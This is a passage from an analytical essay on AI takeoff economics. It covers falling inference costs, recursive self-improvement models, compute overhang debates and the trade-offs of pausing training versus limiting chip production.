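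An emulation that arrived this way would have to compete with AI for the same chips. The 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading language model. If each instance handled 100 conversations at once, the chips would support at least 125,000 AI workers, whereas the emulation would do the thinking of one to five people.

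## How quickly would a slow, costly first system become fast and cheap?

If a human-level system needs all the hardware its owner can afford, there is none left to speed it up or run more copies. Shulman and Sandberg expected that to change only as computers improved, but more efficient software would also let the owner run more copies on the same chips.

Suppose an hour of the first system's work costs $100,000, a thousand times what a skilled person would charge. If computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year and the software stayed the same, the cost would take about 17 years to fall to $100. If the cost fell as quickly as the price of existing AI abilities has been falling, it would reach $100 in about three or four years.

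### The price of a fixed ability

*The Price of Progress* uses the cost of running whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how fast prices fall. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the lowest price any company charged for them. They left out models that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then measured how the cost of reaching a given score changed. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a test of repairing software, but with only 13 data points, the researchers couldn't rule out no change.

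They summarise the trend as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The time needed for a thousandfold fall is

years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln (yearly fall)

which gives 4.3 years for a fivefold yearly fall and 3 years for a tenfold one.

Epoch AI's estimates are higher. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the rate of decline in the underlying study as 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance.

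The gap is partly due to counting tokens instead of tests. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so if the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. *The Price of Progress* also starts a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and includes almost ten times as many models per test. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate covers the cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level since 2023, so it accounts for the extra tokens and is much closer to the range of 5 to 10.

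Zhu's own index falls far more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It averages the list prices of all models on sale and adjusts for their capability, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that is good enough. Different ways of handling errors in the capability scores give yearly falls of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold. Weighting by use may matter even more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, prices fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and 21-fold with more weight on heavily used models.

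That index measures the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the only available counts of tokens per task came from a single survey in the summer of 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, main index | Price per token, averaged over models on sale | 1.7× | 13.5 |
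| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | Computation needed for a given score | 3× | 6.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Lowest cost of a given test score | 5–10× | 3–4.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Lowest cost of reaching a given performance | 13× | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given performance | 9–900× | 1–3.1 |

The owner of a human-level system would look for the cheapest way to get the same work done, so the estimates of a 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in price are the most relevant to its running costs. The number of copies that existing chips can run grows more slowly, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins reduce the price without freeing any chips. Better algorithms alone contribute about a threefold gain each year, so a thousandfold gain on a fixed set of chips would take a little over six years.

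Some improvements make a system cheaper without making it faster. If researchers fit more conversations on each chip, for example, the cost falls but each copy runs no faster. Other improvements do both. Erdil's rule of thumb implies that a model with the same performance and a hundredth of the parameters would write about ten times as fast. A model that solves problems with half the tokens would finish in half the time.

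These averages may understate how quickly a new ability becomes cheaper. *The Price of Progress* also sorted models by GPQA-Diamond score and found that the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the cost of human-level AI fell at the faster rate, it would drop a thousandfold in about two years.

But tests may exaggerate the gains. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on standard tests. It also suspects that models below some size can't do general-purpose work well, regardless of training. A human-level system has to handle whatever work its users give it, so its cost could fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

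### The newest systems cost more

The cost of using the best available model has been rising. On the same three tests, *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of getting the record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. In the paper's example, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much as before. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its reasoning model o3 on a set of visual puzzles.

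The first human-level AI will probably be one of the newest and most expensive systems of its day. Its starting cost would therefore depend on the rising trend, and its later cost on the falling one.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can do leave out the cost of doing them. He notes that over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If every parameter were used to produce every token, computation per task would have grown 400 million-fold. Chips became cheaper over the same period, but not nearly fast enough to offset that growth.

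A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that the bills grew because leading models went from doing tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take hours. People also charge more for longer jobs. On tasks where a model succeeds half the time, the post finds that the model costs about 3% as much as a person, and this share hasn't risen as models have improved.

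That figure counts only successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, each completed task costs about 6% of what a person would cost, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked. The true cost would still have to be much higher than this estimate for current systems to resemble the expensive first machine in Sandberg's early case. If the pattern continues up to human level, the first human-level AI will already be cheaper than the people it can replace. It would be expensive at first only if developers reached human level by using much more computation on each task than they do now.

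### Would AI researchers speed this up?

People have done most of the research behind these price falls. Human-level AI could take over this research and start the loop Shulman described in 2008, in which AIs that do research make their own software more efficient. Recent papers measure the loop's strength with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

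Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Let *A* be software efficiency and *E* research effort. Then

rate of change of *A* = constant × *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *λ* measures how much additional researchers speed up the work and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The returns parameter is *r* = *λ*/*β*.

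Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer and progress fades. The table assumes that *β* is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace of gains in training efficiency from software:

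| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 5–6 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1.4 | 11 days | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | half a day | 10 months |

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the averages for those fields, Chan's team calculates that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

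The equation is no longer believable by the last row, since nobody could find, test and install an improvement that doubles efficiency in half a day. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time for any *r* above 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

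The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90% range includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which misses contributors from outside the field. Their data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and gains that depended on bigger computers may have made the software research look more productive than it was. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could make them too low. They also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AIs that can work as researchers depends on how efficiently developers can run a model.

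Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for some of this uncertainty by running a simulation many times with different inputs. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and it holds the number of chips constant. The main inputs are:

- how much faster software improves once these systems start work (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8);
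- the value of *r* at that point (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2);
- how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits (a million to 10^16 times).

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth. A year's worth is progress at the recent rate from chips and software together, which is roughly a tenfold increase in effective training computation (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), so three years' worth is a thousandfold increase. By the paper's own account, this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers are unreliable, particularly the distance to the limits.

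According to Forethought, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a millionfold increase in effective computation might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In Forethought's scenario, 30,000 systems running at 30 times human speed would become 30 million running at 120 times. As with spare hardware, most of the gain goes into the number and quality of the systems, and very little into serial speed.

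The scenario's assumed starting speed looks high. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun worked at about an engineer's pace or slower. If AI researchers were no faster than that, a company would need 900 of them instead of 30 to replace each person, and even 900 would be enough only where they could do the research in parallel.

Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff included growing hardware and the years in which AI does only part of the research. Forethought's later paper, which he co-wrote, leaves both out to examine software after full automation more closely. Its results are conservative about hardware, since companies would almost certainly keep adding chips.

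### Experiments need chips

AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have less than a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, because running the researchers would also use some of the chips.

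How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Forethought assumes that it partly can, however scarce experiments become. Davidson assumes that thinking is harder to substitute for the other things research needs. If Davidson's formula gives thinking and these other inputs equal weight, 900 times as much thinking, with no increase in the other inputs, would speed up research 30-fold under Forethought's assumption (ρ = 0), but only 3.7-fold with ρ = −0.5, the value Davidson took from economics. Forethought's median speed-up of 8 lies between the two.

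Direct evidence is scarce. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would work 40% more slowly. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a thousandth of the computing power would work at about 22% of the usual pace, so a thousand of them would do as much as 216 do now. That would still be an enormous gain, but the estimate rests on researchers' guesses about conditions they have never worked under. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect from how AI companies had divided their budgets between staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

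The answer may depend on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might get better at it. But small tests can miss an idea that, like the transformer, works much better on large models.

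Ideas that work only at large scale cause a further problem, because even when researchers find them, they may not have enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. If *T* is the computing power available for training, then

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. Actual progress depends less strictly on scale, but even a weaker dependence would make *r* lower on fixed hardware than in the past.

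AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining part. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that share.

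### Steps that take a fixed time

Large training runs can take three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until its training is finished. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how this delay limits AI self-improvement. He defines a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how quickly further gains become harder. When this number is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of models.

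An extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however many researchers there are. If the number is 2 and a new generation takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months. With a three-month cycle, it could quadruple in six months. Burtsev's calculations illustrate how the loop works and aren't forecasts, but they show why the very short doubling times in the table above are unlikely.

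Companies may be able to shorten the cycle. They can improve an existing model several times without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training gets a model to the same level sooner. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which some software gains go toward shorter training runs, and reached the same general conclusion. Chan and colleagues mention the same workarounds but say it is unclear how far they can go.

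### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of software progress > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each additional index point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

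The actual gain seems to be smaller. In February 2025, AI coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Models have since improved by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own work and engineering is only part of research.

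But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software improvement. If that is right and research effort has grown at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% gain. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself, and even weaker evidence about next year.

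AI's share of AI research work is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements, in which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. But in October, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

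Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers and its results are easy to measure. Some of the acceleration could then come before human-level AI in the sense used here. The first system able to do the rest of a skilled person's work would have benefited from that research, so it would be less likely to start out slow and expensive.

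If the first system is expensive anyway, its cost determines when the loop can begin. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. At about 500,000 tokens for a day of a researcher's work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computation to run than today's. The number is about half that if based on the Bun project, where Claude wrote roughly 920,000 tokens for each day of an engineer's work it replaced. A first system that needed a thousand times as much computation could still do the work of 10,000 to 20,000 researchers, more than the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ for research.

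If the first system needed a million times as much computing power, the same chips could run only 10 to 20 copies, and people would still do nearly all the research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, as it has recently, they would need about six years to make the system a thousand times more efficient, or less if the company kept adding chips. Until then, the AI copies would do little to speed up the research.

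## Would delaying AI make a later jump larger?

If AI companies stopped developing more capable systems for two years while factories kept making chips, the first system after the pause would have more hardware to run on. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate throughout the pause, it would end up 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large. A system that could have run as a million copies before the pause could run as 6.25 million after it. Nearly all of the increase would be in the number of copies, since newer chips have raised the top speed of a single copy only slowly.

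If AI arrived late, people would miss the years in which they could have got used to fewer copies of it. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the World Wide Web as a mild example of such a jump. The Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many of them connected to modems or networks.

### Sandberg's remedies

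In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered three ways to avoid a late, sharp jump: removing the software obstacles to AI now, hastening brain emulation, or slowing Moore's law. He had doubts about all three. He thought removing the obstacles was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would already have done it, and he asked who would want to slow Moore's law.

Sandberg was more hopeful about emulation, because people could speed it up immediately by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. He wanted it to arrive while hardware was still the limit, so that it would spread gradually. But if the neuroscience took too long, spare hardware would build up, as it would with AI. That now looks more likely, since cell models lag behind both scanning and computing power. Emulation research might also produce insights that lead to AI. Sandberg considered this relatively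 good news, because the AI would then arrive early, with little spare hardware.

He also suggested preparing institutions for a late breakthrough, for example with incentives that limit arms races. But after decades of disappointing progress, few people would pay to maintain precautions against something that seems unlikely.

### OpenAI's case for arriving early

Sam Altman made a version of this argument part of OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, a stricter standard than human-level AI. In a passage quoted in the discussion post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Coordination seemed easier if AGI came soon, and takeoff would probably be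 slower "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

Altman argued more generally that people and institutions adapt better if they encounter weaker systems before stronger ones. But he expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Lintz tried to state the strongest version of this case, though neither fully accepted it. They grant that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better than a slow takeoff soon, but argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023, there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and training took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more developers in more countries, with more spare hardware.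 They say a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger overhang.

The trade makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Hadshar and Lintz think it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments usually regulate in response to something they can see, and people adapt to a technology partly by using it. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Another guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three later. If both were right, the three lost months would be worth 30 months before takeoff, five times what the pause gained.

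A participant in the discussion of Altman's post objected that AI arriving very early could also come with a large surplus of computing power, because companies weren't yet using as much as they could. Someone replied that Altman probably meant stopping work for, say, ten years, after which a small cluster or even a laptop might be able to run the system. Such a halt does differ from ten more years of research, because the first new system after it gets ten years' worth of new chips at once, whereas continued research lets increasingly capable systems use the chips as they arrive.

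### MIRI's reply

If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it suicidal to race ahead to avoid an overhang. MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked when he and Sandberg gave their talk.

One of its objections is that intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved from apelike ancestors in small steps but quickly by evolutionary standards, and industrial civilisation arrived even faster, so other animals had no time to adapt meaningfully. Similarly, an AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be just capable enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand much faster AIs could soon follow. The website argues that there is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while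 a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

That comparison shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not how soon anyone could build it. At the recent pace of progress, making software a thousand times more efficient on the same hardware would take about six years, though it might take only two if AI took over the research. Faster gains would weaken Altman's case, because more efficient software would create a surplus of computing power even if the first system used every available chip.

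MIRI also denies that getting AI sooner helps to make it safe. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to make one reliably care about what its developers want. Building more of them sooner doesn't solve that. The website cites Soares's argument that alignment requires serial effort, meaning work that has to be done in sequence. If so, a delay would provide time that extra researchers can't replace. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of safety research, and says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. During a pause, researchers could spend longer studying the models they already have, but they couldn't study stronger ones, which may go wrong in new ways.

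McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, might be a reason, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from them. McAleese lists a hardware overhang among the things that could increase AI risk. On his figures, and ignoring other dangers, a two-year pause would be worthwhile if the extra chips made during it raised the risk by less than about two percentage points.

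Finally, MIRI charges that Altman didn't believe his own argument, because he used it in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* raised the same contradiction when Altman was seeking money for chip manufacturing. Astral Codex Ten was already sceptical of OpenAI's promises, and its *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the company to an oil company that carries on as normal while planning to get everything right at some indefinite future time.

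Altman's conduct is evidence about his motives and doesn't refute the argument, but it does affect whether the strategy could work. If a company gets AI sooner by building larger training clusters, those clusters can run a great many copies of the finished system, so an early arrival no longer means a small surplus of computing power.

### Would chips keep accumulating?

The 6.25-fold increase assumes that companies keep increasing their chip purchases at the same rate during the pause. A pause might slow those purchases, because customers and investors attracted by better AI pay for much of the hardware. The economist Li Gan acknowledges in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that limits on AI development can change the incentive to invest, but his model assumes that computing power keeps growing regardless.

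A drop in spending would take time to affect the total, because companies keep using the chips they already have. The table assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year for a long time before the pause, that no chips are retired, and that price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year.

| Spending on AI chips during the pause | World stock after two years, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 6.25 |
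| Stays at its starting level | 3.8 |
| Falls by half at once | 2.4 |
| Falls by nine-tenths at once | 1.3 |

Weaker demand would shrink the surplus considerably, but the stock would almost quadruple even if spending stopped growing. The figures in the lower rows are probably a little too high, since chip designers with fewer sales would have less to spend on developing better chips.

### Four ways to delay

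How much the surplus grows also depends on what a policy stops. Suppose that, with no policy, human-level software would first work two years from now. Each policy in the next table lasts two years, and any limit on chips is strict enough to keep the world's stock of them constant.

| Policy | When the software first works | Chip stock at that time, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | 6.25 |
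| Pause training | Year 4 | 39 |
| Pause deployment of the finished system | Year 2, with release in year 4 | 6.25, rising to 39 by release |
| Limit chip production | Year 2 | 1 |
| Pause training and limit chip production | Year 4 | 6.25 |

Pausing only training creates the largest surplus. Companies could still sell access to existing models, so they would have the money and a reason to buy chips. If researchers also kept making models three times as efficient to run each year, each chip could run nine times as many copies after two years, on top of the increase in the table.

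Pausing deployment doesn't change how much hardware exists when the system first works, except that lost sales might slow chip purchases. But the public would encounter the system two years later, when 6.25 times as many copies could run. Hadshar and Lintz add that if one developer holds a system back, others may eventually release something similar, so people would still face it, with less time to prepare.

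Limiting chip production is the only policy here that would make the surplus smaller than it would otherwise be. Sandberg couldn't see who would want to do this, but a commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post thought chip factories might be easier to coordinate than software. Chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries, so a few participants could slow it for everyone. A strict limit would probably delay the software too, because researchers need chips for experiments and training.

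If policy limits both training and chip growth, human-level AI arrives two years later, with the same surplus as without any policy. The overhang argument is therefore a strong objection to pausing training alone, but not to a pause that also stops chip growth.

### What the extra chips do to a takeoff

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models a single developer whose computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it pauses. It defines takeoff as the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the developer goes at full speed, using half of its computing power for research on more capable systems, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

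Research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so four times as much computing doubles the speed. After a pause of *d* months, a developer that goes back to spending half of its computing power on this research completes the takeoff in

months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(*d*/12))

| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 18 |
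| 12 months | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 |

A one-year pause therefore shortens takeoff by almost seven months and postpones its end by only about five. That is close to the commenter's guess of three months lost for every six gained. If a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months before it, the developer loses useful time overall. Limits on chips would prevent some of this shortening. If computing power only doubled during the pause instead of quadrupling, takeoff would last 14.4 months, and if it didn't grow at all, takeoff would still last 18.

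The developer doesn't have to use the surplus for speed, though. After a year, it could repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. Gan calculates that moving research computing to safety for the first year, and then repeating the original path, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the developer instead returns to its full research share after a similar pause, the risk is 20%. That pause also starts six weeks later, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but in this model the faster takeoff cancels only a small part of the pause's benefit.

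The benefit depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured in these terms. Gan assumes that a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, a figure he fitted to another AI Futures Project judgement. He finds that if safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no policy with at most a year's delay could keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling. One policy works as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. It puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then an eighth into development and the rest into safety until takeoff ends. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe under this policy is 8%. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, a loss Gan values at 13% of the services they would otherwise have received over five years.

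Faster chip growth makes this policy work better. In a version of the model where danger comes only from having a powerful system, not from creating a stronger one, the policy needs safety research to be 3.3% more productive than the theoretical minimum if computing power doubles every six months. The figure rises to 10.6% if computing power doubles every two years, and to 17% if it doesn't grow. The chips that could shorten the takeoff can also support safety research, if somebody can make the developer stick to the slower schedule.

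### Rivals and secret restarts

A rival makes that schedule harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that both pause development, one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly restarts on the first day, it catches up in 12 months, which is longer than its original lag because it can no longer copy new ideas from the leader. Because chips accumulate during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The visible gap stays the same, but there is less time to discover cheating and respond.

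Each country accepts only as much monitoring as the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's main example, that is enough to deter cheating as long as catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause. Other assumptions give different dates:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
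| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The example stops applying then, because the pause would end before the country that is behind could catch up. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the dates are only illustrations. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because computing power grows, so also freezing the chip stock would remove this source of instability.

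If both countries comply, the risk of catastrophe in the model falls from 80% in a race to 27% after a one-year pause and 7% after a two-year pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until its own takeoff finishes, a two-year pause lowers the risk from 99% to 79%.

### Chip growth in the 2026 proposals

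In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Fortune (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI said its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in 2026 for slower progress, which according to Gan could give safety work another year or two. If chip production carried on as before, there would be 2.5 times as many chips after a slowdown equivalent to a one-year full stop, and 6.25 times as many after the equivalent of two years. A two-week pause would add only about 4%.

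The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading developer. Gan describes them as a pause in which all computing power serves customers, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that AI research may use only models at least a set number of months old, and a cap on monthly risk. All four restrict how developers use their chips but don't limit how many they have. The pause would also keep customer revenue coming in to pay for more chips.

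Reserving minimum shares of computing power for other uses limits work on making systems more capable less and less as the total grows. In the group's example, 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capability work, a tenth of the half that Gan assumes at full speed. But if total computing power quadruples every year, 5% of it will equal the original half after about 20 months. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit growth in the computing power used to create new models, which would address part of the problem. Even then, companies could keep adding chips to run finished models.

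The group's most ambitious proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. As Gan describes it, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training could take place only in audited clusters. Counting chips makes cheating harder, but it doesn't stop the stock of chips from growing. After five years, the stock would be about 98 times as large at 2.5-fold growth a year, and 1,024 times as large at the fourfold rate in Gan's models. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the agreement can't be sustained after month 18.9, less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. Gan says that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety research could extend that limit, and that such terms would decide whether Plan A's pause could last.
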